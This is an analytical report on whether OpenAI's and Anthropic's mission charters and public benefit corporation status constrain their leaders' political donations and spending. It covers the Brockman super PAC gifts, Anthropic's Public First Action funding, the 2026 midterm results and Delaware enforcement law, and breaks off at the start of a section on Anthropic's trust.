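# Can an AI lab's mission charter constrain its leaders' political activity?

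## What a charter is and what counts as political activity

OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI systems, are businesses with a stated purpose beyond profit. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable work better than people, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The people who run these companies also take part in American politics, some as very large donors. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given his own money to a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, while Anthropic has put company money into a political group. Whether a mission to benefit humanity limits such spending, or only gives the spenders a reason for it, depends largely on which document contains the mission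 and who owns the money.

### Three things called a charter

Corporate lawyers use "charter" for the certificate of incorporation, the document filed with a state to create a company. Companies also publish charters of principles, and many people use the word loosely for any statement of mission. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement under which California let OpenAI restructure, uses "PBC Delaware charter" for the certificate and "OpenAI Charter" for a page on the company's website.

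OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company with a public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires each such company to name one or more specific public benefits in its certificate. Anthropic's stated benefit, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Companies can amend this wording. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) compared successive versions of Anthropic's certificate and found that the 2021 version instead used the phrase "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity." OpenAI has less freedom to change its wording. Under the California agreement, the nonprofit that controls the company must approve any amendment to the article that states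 the mission, and must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents.

The certificate is the only one of the three that a court can apply directly, as Delaware's Court of Chancery did in July 2026. Greco and Guarnera (2026) describe the case in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*. Directors of MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation short of cash, had approved a deal that let two lenders raise their holding from about 25 percent of the common stock to nearly 85 percent, and other stockholders sued. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best price for stockholders. The judge held that directors of a public benefit corporation have a wider duty, because they must also weigh the benefit named in the certificate. He dismissed the suit because the directors were informed and had no personal stake. The stockholders had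 complained only about money, so he did not have to decide whether the board had adequately considered the public benefit.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power," to minimize conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders, and to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and help it instead. It also argues that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, so the company must itself work at the cutting edge. The Charter does not mention donations, candidates or elections. Neither does *Our principles*, a newer list published by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), although he does write that democratic processes, and not just AI labs, should settle key decisions about AI. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) pointed out that his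 list leaves out the promise to help a rival. The 2018 Charter stayed online, however. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the new principles as shaping "how we engage in public policy," where "we" is the company.

A published charter has no legal force of its own, but OpenAI's has a limited connection to the courts. In the California Attorney General's agreement with the OpenAI nonprofit, the company undertakes to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission," and a San Francisco court settles disputes between the two parties. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, reads this as a duty to adopt the Charter. The agreement's wording is weaker, and the coalition has had to ask OpenAI whether it still stands by the Charter's promise to help a rival.

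A mission statement is a sentence or two on what an organization is for, and its legal weight depends on which document it appears in. OpenAI's mission appears in its certificate, where a court can use it, and on web pages, where a court generally cannot. The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (February 2026) reported how a single edit had changed the statement. Google printed its motto, "Don't Be Evil," in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but even there the words were not legally binding, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

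### Three ways to attach a mission to a company

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The Delaware Code does not rank these interests. The company must report to its stockholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it need not report to the public unless its own rules require it. Only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balance. The balancing duty covers how the board manages "the business and affairs" of the corporation, so it does not obviously apply to a check that an executive writes from a private bank account.

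In a foundation-owned firm, a charitable foundation or trust holds the controlling shares, often because a founder left them to it. The Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg are controlled this way. The charitable purpose belongs to the foundation, and the firm can be an ordinary business whose profits pay for grants. If the foundation restrains the political activity of the firm's executives, it does so through its votes and its choice of directors.

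In a nonprofit-controlled company, a nonprofit with its own mission chooses the board or can overrule it. OpenAI, the main example, is also a public benefit corporation. Its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns only about a quarter of the stock, as The Week reported, but a special class of shares gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity." OpenAI's certificate of incorporation also contains an unusually strict clause that requires the company's board to consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits, on safety and security issues. It is unclear whether a campaign against a safety law would count as a safety issue because, as Not For Private Gain complains, OpenAI has never publicly explained what the phrase covers.

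Anthropic has a variant of this arrangement. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board through shares that carry no right to profits. Under the plan in Anthropic's share filing, a single share held by the seven co-founders' own company will carry 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, enough for the founders, whose politics are part of this report's question, to outvote all other stockholders combined.

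### Where political money goes and who reports it

Most corporate political money goes into lobbying, the attempt to influence officials by supplying them with information and argument. Bonica (2016), in *Avenues of influence*, counted at least $5.18 billion of corporate spending on federal lobbying in the 2010 election cycle, against about $246 million on federal campaigns. Lobbyists must register and file quarterly reports with Congress. Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid's *Lobbying Registration* (2025), for example, is addressed to the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate. Bombardini and Trebbi (2025), in *The Political Power of Firms*, note that the quarterly reports rarely include which politician a lobbyist approached or what the lobbyist asked for, and that the law exempts people who spend less than 20 percent of their time on lobbying. A chief executive who visits a few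 senators a year would normally be exempt.

A company political committee, or corporate PAC, gives candidates money that comes from individuals. Congress barred corporations from giving to federal candidates in 1907, and the ban still holds. But a company can set up a separate fund and invite its managers and shareholders to contribute up to $5,000 each a year. The company may not reimburse these donors, directly or through bonuses, according to *Who can and can't contribute to the SSF*, a guide from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees federal campaign finance. It may pay the fund's running costs without limit, and the FEC's *Fundraising for a separate segregated fund (SSF)* confirms that nobody has to report those payments to the agency. The fund itself must file reports, like other federal political committees.

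Super PACs can take much larger sums. According to the FEC's *Nonconnected PAC Operations, Part 1* (2026), they may accept unlimited contributions from companies, unions and individuals, provided that they give nothing to candidates and spend only on independent campaigning. But in 2024 the agency decided that its coordination rules don't cover canvassing scripts and leaflets, so a super PAC can now plan its door-knocking with a campaign. Super PACs must report their donors, including the occupation and employer of anyone who gives more than $200, so a lab leader's personal gift appears in the public record next to the lab's name. However, a donor may be an organization that got its money elsewhere, and the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* warns that the original source is not necessarily disclosed.

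Federal contractors may not give to super PACs or spend any money on federal elections. This ban applies to an AI lab that holds a contract to sell its models to government agencies, but its executives may still give their own money.

Political money whose original source is hidden usually passes through a 501(c)(4) group, a "social welfare" nonprofit that may do some campaigning and usually need not name its donors. Both companies and individuals can give to these groups, and Bombardini and Trebbi call the gifts completely untraceable for researchers and voters. Stockholders can learn little more, since federal rules do not require public companies to disclose most of their political spending. Congress has blocked the Securities and Exchange Commission from writing such a rule since 2016, according to *Corporate Political Activity*, a primer from the Center for Political Accountability,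 which presses companies for disclosure.

On paper, a mission constrains leaders' personal gifts less than any other kind of political activity. A leader acting in a personal capacity uses his or her own money and name, and the candidate or committee that receives the gift reports it. It is harder to tell whether the gift is personal in substance, and the research points both ways. Bonica matched 3,736 of the 4,493 chief executives and directors who served at Fortune 500 companies in July 2012 to records of political donations, and found that they mostly gave according to their own ideology, much less strategically than their companies' PACs. Bombardini and Trebbi cite newer work by Teso, who found that executives' and directors' gifts to a member of Congress rise by 11 percent once the member joins a committee that matters to their firm. An increase of that size leaves plenty of room for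 personal conviction, but it shows that a gift from a private account can also serve the company, and the donor's name doesn't reveal how far it does. Neither study looked at companies with a mission like OpenAI's.

A leader can publicly endorse a candidate or party by name without spending money or filing anything. The endorsement uses the leader's reputation, part of which usually belongs to the company. If the company pays to advertise its support, that is election spending and carries reporting duties.

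### Constraint and rationalization

A mission constrains a leader when it makes them give up, reduce or change political activity they would otherwise have carried out. A leader rationalizes when they cite the mission to justify something they would have done anyway. The test is whether the mission stopped or changed a donation the leader wanted to make.

Suppose the head of a lab plans to give $10 million to a super PAC that opposes a safety law. If the board objects that the gift contradicts the company's stated purpose and the leader halves it, the mission has constrained the gift. If the leader instead gives the full sum and explains that electing candidates friendly to AI will spread its benefits to everyone, the mission has not constrained the gift, even if the explanation is sincere. A mission might also prompt a gift that the leader would never have considered without it, such as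 one to candidates who want stricter rules for AI. That is a real effect but not a constraint, because the leader has given up nothing.

The test is harder to apply because it concerns donations that nobody made. Bombardini and Trebbi describe a similar problem with political threats: a company that gets its way by threatening a politician never has to spend the money, so its influence doesn't appear in the data. A mission that reliably deterred leaders from certain donations would also leave no trace in donation records. Outsiders can look for a donation that a leader withdrew after an internal objection, or for one refused under a pre-clearance rule, which requires approval before a donation is made. They can also compare leaders' giving at similar companies with and without a mission. They then have to check why a leader held back. In 2010 the retailer Target gave $150,000 to a group backing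 a candidate for governor of Minnesota and, as Bonica recounts, faced a nationwide boycott. If an executive cancels a donation for fear of a similar boycott, the constraint comes from customers rather than the charter.

There are four main views on whether a mission constrains leaders' politics. The first is that it does, because a written purpose creates enforceable duties that extend to political conduct. Skeptics answer that a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity can justify almost any donation and so rules out none. Others think a charter should not govern leaders' private politics, since people who run companies still have a citizen's right to donate and speak. The last view is that outside pressure and specific rules constrain leaders, and a charter matters only to the extent that it gives those pressures and rules a basis.

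## What AI lab leaders have done in politics and how they justified it

The AI industry began to spend heavily on American politics in late 2024, when companies and executives gave millions of dollars to Donald Trump's inauguration. By September 2026, AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry super PACs and to nonprofits that keep their donors secret, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center, which lobbies for tighter campaign finance law. OpenAI's president gave his own money, and OpenAI says the company gave nothing, whereas most of the money from Anthropic came from the company.

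### The Brockman donations

In 2025, Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, and another $12.5 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light regulation of AI. Their gifts totaled $50 million, according to the federal election records cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. This total is different from the $50 million that Leading the Future said the couple would give to it alone over 2025 and 2026.

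Nobody else in OpenAI's leadership gave on that scale. Sam Altman's largest contributions in 2025 were $7,000 to a fund for Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, and $6,600 to the Democratic Party of Virginia, although he had also given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, gave $3,500 to a Republican congressman. Three leaders under the same company mission gave to different parties, in amounts that differed by a factor of thousands. This fits Bonica's finding that executives mostly follow their own ideology.

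Brockman told WIRED in February 2026 that his donations served OpenAI's mission, while OpenAI called them personal. Both accounts can be true, since a founder may personally believe in the company's mission. But unless the gifts are purely personal, OpenAI's directors and the nonprofit that controls the company have reason to ask whether they serve the mission well. Some customers ignored the distinction. QuitGPT, a boycott campaign that began in early 2026, urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions and gave the donations to MAGA Inc. as one of its reasons.

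Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It seeks a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws, known as preemption. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. Leading the Future funds two super PACs, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. An affiliated 501(c)(4) group, Build American AI, campaigns on policy.

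### How OpenAI's staff responded

Some OpenAI employees objected to the donations in February, and the complaints grew in the spring. They saw the money as an attempt by company leadership to block AI regulation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized by Stan (2026) in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability added to the discontent, and employees told the company's global affairs team that they were disappointed. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Chris Lehane, who runs that team, to explain OpenAI's connection to Leading the Future. This account comes from an employee quoted in *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, an article in Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy.

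On May 28 the affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, said it supported a different Illinois bill, one that put safety duties on AI developers, but criticized the bill's requirement for outside audits. The same day Brockman rejected claims that OpenAI was paying for Leading the Future and said the money was his and his wife's.

OpenAI responded to its staff on June 1. According to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026), chief strategy officer Jason Kwon gave employees a preview before the company published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). OpenAI said that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, had no employee-funded PAC, and would be open about any change. Employees could donate or advise campaigns in a personal capacity, and when they did, "they speak for themselves and not OpenAI." The company denied that it directed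 Leading the Future or could see into its operations. Its central statement was that no outside political group "speaks for OpenAI," and it also criticized astroturfing, the practice of passing off a paid campaign as a spontaneous public one.

OpenAI's statement distanced the company from Leading the Future, as staff had asked. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said that he was happy with it and that he disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, was pleased to have something to show congressional staff. But OpenAI put no limit on what its leaders may give. The statement did not mention MAGA Inc., which had received as much money from the Brockmans, or the mission, which Brockman had cited four months earlier as his reason for donating.

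Ten days later, on June 11, Brockman wrote to employees on Slack. He said he felt terrible that Leading the Future kept reflecting on the company and had "become so much of a distraction for people here," and that he and Anna had given $25 million so far and had "no plans to donate more at this time." Leading the Future had told *The New York Times* in February that the second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, but it did not arrive in that quarter or the next. Brockman made no public announcement, and outsiders learned of the change only on September 30, when the *Times* published the message.

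Meanwhile some of his employees were giving money to the other side. In July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that Democratic organizers had founded in June with the backing of tech workers and unions. It campaigns for strong AI safety rules and workers' rights, and against what its founders regard as an attempt by AI billionaires to buy elections. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, described it as a $5 million group, but Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that it had nearly $400,000 in its account at the end of June, when Leading the Future held $31.5 million. More broadly, Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that OpenAI's workers had lined up politically with Anthropic, their direct competitor.

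### How close OpenAI was to Leading the Future

No one disputes that Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had some part in setting up Leading the Future, but accounts differ on how large it was. OpenAI says he was consulted when the group was forming in 2025 and has no involvement now. Lehane told reporters that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way" and that OpenAI did not much like the group's tactics. Transformer reported that he was one of several people who advised on creating the whole network, including the nonprofit. People in AI policy circles also believe that he picked Josh Vlasto, one of the two men who run it. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. That is weak evidence, since organizations often decline to discuss who recommended whom, but it is hard to reconcile with a purely general interest.

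The second dispute is over whether OpenAI funded Build American AI. Nathan Leamer, the group's executive director, wrote to Transformer in early May that four entities funded him, including OpenAI. He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say," although they dealt directly with Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffat. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffat and Vlasto alone made the decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

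These statements could all be close to the truth if Leamer used the company's name to mean its president. He also wrote that Leading the Future pays for his group, so the Brockmans' money may have reached it indirectly. Build American AI does not have to publish its donors, so outsiders cannot check. If Leamer did mean the president, then a senior person inside the network did not distinguish the president's money from the company's, and OpenAI's defense depends on that distinction.

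The network's behavior is also relevant to OpenAI's claim to keep its distance. Within days of the June statement, Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors had run anonymous accounts on the social network X, the sort of tactic OpenAI had just condemned. Over the same weeks, OpenAI and the network moved in the same direction on policy. OpenAI dropped the Illinois liability bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315, which Build American AI then endorsed too. Leading the Future publicly supported New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, after spending millions against the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored it. A year earlier, the network had run a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of such laws.

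This could mean that OpenAI had influence over the group, or that both organizations had noticed how voters felt about AI. Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders gave Leading the Future twice as much as the Brockmans did, has long opposed state AI laws, and another group the firm backs fought both bills. So the super PAC was moving away from its largest donors and toward OpenAI, which is odd for a group in which OpenAI has no say.

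Staff pressure probably led Brockman to stop giving when he was already hesitating. According to Lovely's headline, employees forced him to stop. The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, although it is a rival super PAC and benefits from that account. Brockman's own message partly supports them, because the reason he gave was the effect on staff. But he had already missed the end-of-March deadline for his second $25 million, which fell after the first complaints in February but before the May meeting with Lehane. He also reportedly had doubts about the campaign against Bores, and he said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions.

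Whatever his mix of reasons, Brockman gave up a planned gift, which makes this the clearest case so far of something constraining a lab leader's politics. The mission is harder to credit, because he had cited it as a reason to give in February but not as a reason to stop in June. Many of the employees who objected care about AI safety, and some may have joined OpenAI because of its mission, so it may have influenced him through them. The mission had no effect on the $50 million that the couple had already paid.

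### Anthropic's company money

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October 2025 that managing AI's effects on society should be a matter of "policy over politics." Four months later, on February 12, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that supports AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded the group in November 2025. It has three allied super PACs: Public First, which works with both parties; Jobs and Democracy, for Democrats; and Defending Our Values, for Republicans.

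Anthropic's justification was close to the wording of its mission. It wrote that companies that build AI have a responsibility to help it serve "the public good, not just their own interests." It pointed out that opponents of regulation had far more money, and said that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines." The policies it listed were transparency rules for the most powerful models, a federal framework, limits on preemption unless Congress passes something stronger, export controls on AI chips, and rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. The company argued that these policies would not benefit it as a developer because they mean more scrutiny of firms like itself.

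Reporters assumed that Anthropic's gift to Public First Action was election money. A typical headline was Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). In April a company spokesperson said that Anthropic had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had mentioned the restriction during two months of coverage that assumed the opposite. The misunderstanding was useful to both. It made Public First Action look able to compete with Leading the Future, and it may have attracted other donors and reassured politicians who wanted to support regulation.

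Anthropic forbids the use of its money in elections, but it disclosed this restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. It has not published a reason for the restriction. The law would be reason enough, so the restriction may not be self-restraint.

The restriction also limits less than it seems to. Anthropic's money can pay for policy advertisements that come close to campaigning. In one, Public First Action told people that New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked them to call him. The advertisement did not tell people to vote for him, so it did not necessarily count as political activity under tax rules. If Anthropic pays for a group's educational work, the group can also spend more of its other donors' gifts on candidates. Axios reported that between April and June, Public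 First Action passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy, which spent heavily in support of Bores. That money should have come from other donors if the group kept to Anthropic's terms, though outsiders cannot check.

Anthropic's leaders and staff supported candidates with their own money. Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May 2026, according to election filings described in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. Unlike the company's gift, that money could be spent directly on races. According to Transformer's tracker of election filings, Anthropic employees have personally given $5.29 million to AI-related political groups and candidates. About $3.15 million of that went to Public First, nearly all of it from five people, including Amodei. Dozens of employees also gave up to the legal limit of $7,000 to Bores and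 to Scott Wiener, a California candidate for Congress.

In April Anthropic also set up a conventional corporate PAC. AnthroPAC gives to candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Two co-founders, Jack Clark and Sam McCandlish, each gave it the legal maximum of $5,000. OpenAI has no corporate PAC.

Anthropic gave a second $20 million on July 22, bringing its total to $40 million. This time Anthropic (2026) stated openly that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election at the federal, state or local level. It also expanded its policy demands, arguing that transparency was no longer enough and that governments should be able to check companies' safety claims, fine those that break the rules, and slow or block the release of a model that could cause a catastrophe. Five days earlier,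 Public First Action had announced a $15 million campaign to win over Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

Critics doubt that Anthropic is as disinterested as it says. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that the company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed SB 53, which was far weaker. Anthropic may also benefit from rules it helps write, because they could cost less for a firm that already does most of what they require. Its reputation for caution also helps it recruit and sell. This doesn't prove that the mission was a pretext, but the company's interest and its stated purpose favor the same actions, so we can't tell from the $40 million which one motivated it.

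The share prospectus of October 2026 is more informative, because the company had to tell investors how its politics might hurt them. Anthropic wrote that its positions on AI safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action." It warned of investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). It also disclosed that it had supported political organizations and would probably continue to. The filing does not name Trump, who had attacked Amodei online the month before. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes an Axios report that Anthropic had no plans to change its behavior.

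So Anthropic has continued political activity that it expects to hurt its business in some respects. This is better evidence of sincerity than the donation announcements, although a company can also judge that such activity benefits it overall. It is not evidence that the mission constrains Anthropic's political activity, because the mission, if it had any effect, led the company to do more in politics. Anthropic also admits in its prospectus, as OpenAI avoided doing in June, that statements by its executives could provoke officials. The risk factors include Amodei's own reputation, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. At least when addressing investors, the company treats its leaders' public conduct as its own problem.

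### Meta, which has no such mission

Meta builds AI models but is an ordinary corporation, not a public benefit corporation. It put company money directly into its own super PACs, with separate committees for Democrats and Republicans, to influence state elections. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million. Meta said the spending would defend American innovation against inconsistent state rules.

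The labs with missions seem to have been more restrained with company money. Meta paid for election campaigns directly, while OpenAI says it gave nothing and Anthropic barred the use of its gifts for that purpose. But a lab that sells its models to federal agencies could not lawfully have spent money this way in federal races, so contracts may explain the difference as well as missions do. The labs with missions compare less favorably on policy. Meta and Leading the Future both argue against a patchwork of state laws, and Brockman supported Leading the Future in the name of benefiting humanity. Meta, which has no public mission, reached much the same politics out of commercial interest.

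### What the money achieved in 2026

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Stan takes the figure from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Campaign Legal Center's figure is much higher, at $180 million, because it counts what donors gave, including to nonprofits, rather than what the committees spent on races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the total at $250 million when it includes the cryptocurrency industry's committees, which used the same methods.

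Most of the AI money went into the primaries, in which each party chooses its candidates. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from election records that Leading the Future and the Public First network spent $50.7 million on primaries. Of that, $21.3 million was spent for or against Bores, who was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. By Stan's slightly higher count, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

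Neither side got what it paid for. In April, Transformer had suggested that Public First might be a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's money for elections. Public First outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one in New York and still lost. Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose, and he did, though its spending may not have been the cause. But the winner held views on AI similar to his, and by then Leading the Future had endorsed the law that Bores had sponsored.

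The industry was more cautious in the November general election. A week before the vote, Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The campaign finance experts he interviewed thought the groups had noticed how much voters disliked AI, and data centers in particular. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, where a win is weak evidence that the money had an effect. In its largest effort in a competitive race, two affiliated super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline."

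*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that the pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories. Most of the Republicans that either AI camp supported in the closest races lost. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Leading the Future ended the elections with just over $20 million left to spend.

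The results make it harder to interpret lab leaders' future political activity. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If he and others give less in 2028, disappointment with the results will be a simpler explanation than the mission.

### Boards, trustees and attorneys general

No board or trust is known to have acted on any of these gifts. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's directors, or the nonprofit that appoints them, reviewed the Brockmans' donations before or after the couple made them. In its June statement, OpenAI mentioned no review and announced no procedure for future gifts. No state attorney general is known to have acted either, including those of California and Delaware, who had negotiated over OpenAI's mission months before the donations became a public controversy.

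Anthropic's gifts fell more naturally under board oversight, since the board is responsible for the company's money. Neither of the company's announcements identifies who approved the $40 million or mentions whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, had a view. Directors and trustees may have raised questions in private, as boards seldom publish their discussions. OpenAI's employees are the only people known to have objected and then seen a leader change course, though they had no formal power over Brockman's money.

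## The case that a charter binds leaders, and who could enforce it

People who think a mission limits its leaders' politics can point to the certificates of incorporation of OpenAI and Anthropic, which contain the companies' missions and let an outside body choose directors. Getting from there to a leader's donations takes four premises:

1. The mission is a legal duty of the company's directors.
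2. The company's officers, such as its chief executive and president, answer to those directors.
3. Directors or a court can sanction an officer whose political activity harms the mission.
4. Somebody has both standing, the legal right to bring the case, and the will to bring it.

If any of these is false, the argument fails. They run roughly from the easiest to defend to the hardest.

### What Delaware requires of directors

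Directors of a public benefit corporation have a legal duty to the mission, because section 365 of the Delaware Code requires them to balance it with other interests. Section 362 defines a public benefit broadly enough for any AI lab, covering any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders as such.

But section 365 makes the duty easy to satisfy. On any decision that involves the balance, directors meet it if they were informed, had no personal stake, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." A board that read a memo on a $20 million political gift, discussed it and had one sensible reason for it would almost certainly meet this standard. Owning company stock does not, on its own, give a director a conflict of interest. If directors without a conflict get the balance wrong,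 the statute does not treat the mistake as bad faith or disloyalty unless the certificate says so. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, so these directors would usually pay nothing.

The duty is more useful to a board that already wants to put the mission first. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered far more than the company's advisers thought it was worth, so the directors would have breached their duty to stockholders by refusing, even if they thought he would be a bad owner of a public forum. The board of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern. By the same reasoning, a lab's board could refuse to pay for a lobbying campaign that would raise profits but hurt the public, and stockholders would have little ground to complain. The statute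 does not put similar pressure on a board to refuse if it wants to fund the campaign.

The reporting rule in section 366 may matter more for politics than the duty does. Every two years, the company must give stockholders a statement of the board's objectives for the public benefit, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. This turns a vague purpose into goals that outsiders can compare with donations if the company publishes them. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists five goals, one of which is that AI safety becomes "a universal practice backstopped by law." A donation by Anthropic to a group that fights safety laws would contradict that goal. But a board writes its own objectives and can change them, and the statute does not require outside certification. The experts ABC News interviewed thought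 Anthropic had wide leeway in how to measure its benefit to society.

No member of the public can enforce any of this. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to a person because of that person's interest in the public benefit, so the humanity that both labs promise to serve cannot sue. Under section 367, stockholders can sue over the balance only if, alone or together, they own at least 2 percent of the shares. At a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million are enough, if that is less than 2 percent. The right to defend the mission in court therefore belongs to investors, whose financial interest the mission is supposed to temper.

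### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI became OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints its directors. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* calls this the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. OpenAI had earlier proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but changed its plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it, according to the Delaware Attorney General's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025).

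The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to sell or merge important assets, or to create other stock that elects directors. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that tracks the terms, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had not amended its certificate since the restructuring. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and the coalition wants it to confirm that the Foundation's powers will survive the sale. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, said in an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the terms before the sale.

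The two attorneys general secured 20 concessions in return for not opposing the deal. Most of the company's directors must be independent, and directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training in their duties. The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, with the first due in autumn 2026. None of the terms in the coalition's list mentions donations, lobbying or any other political activity. The closest is the condition on the OpenAI Charter, quoted in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, but a state lawyer would have to read the Charter's principles very broadly to cover a super PAC.

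The Foundation's strongest power is over AI models. Its Safety and Security Committee has a contractual right to approve company actions on safety and security, and can hold back a release. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs it, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for two delays, had caused others by requesting more data, and had met no resistance. These delays are a partial answer to Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit has now done so on model releases, though the public doesn't know which ones or why.

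Political spending would be harder for the Foundation to take up, because its board and the company's have nearly the same members. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard from October 2026, counts 11 Foundation directors. Only two of them, Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher appointed in September, do not also sit on the company's board. The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have staff to support their oversight. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit in court as a "grantmaking organization." Such a body would have to make an unusual effort to investigate whether the president's private donations harm the mission.

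### Anthropic's trust and its founders

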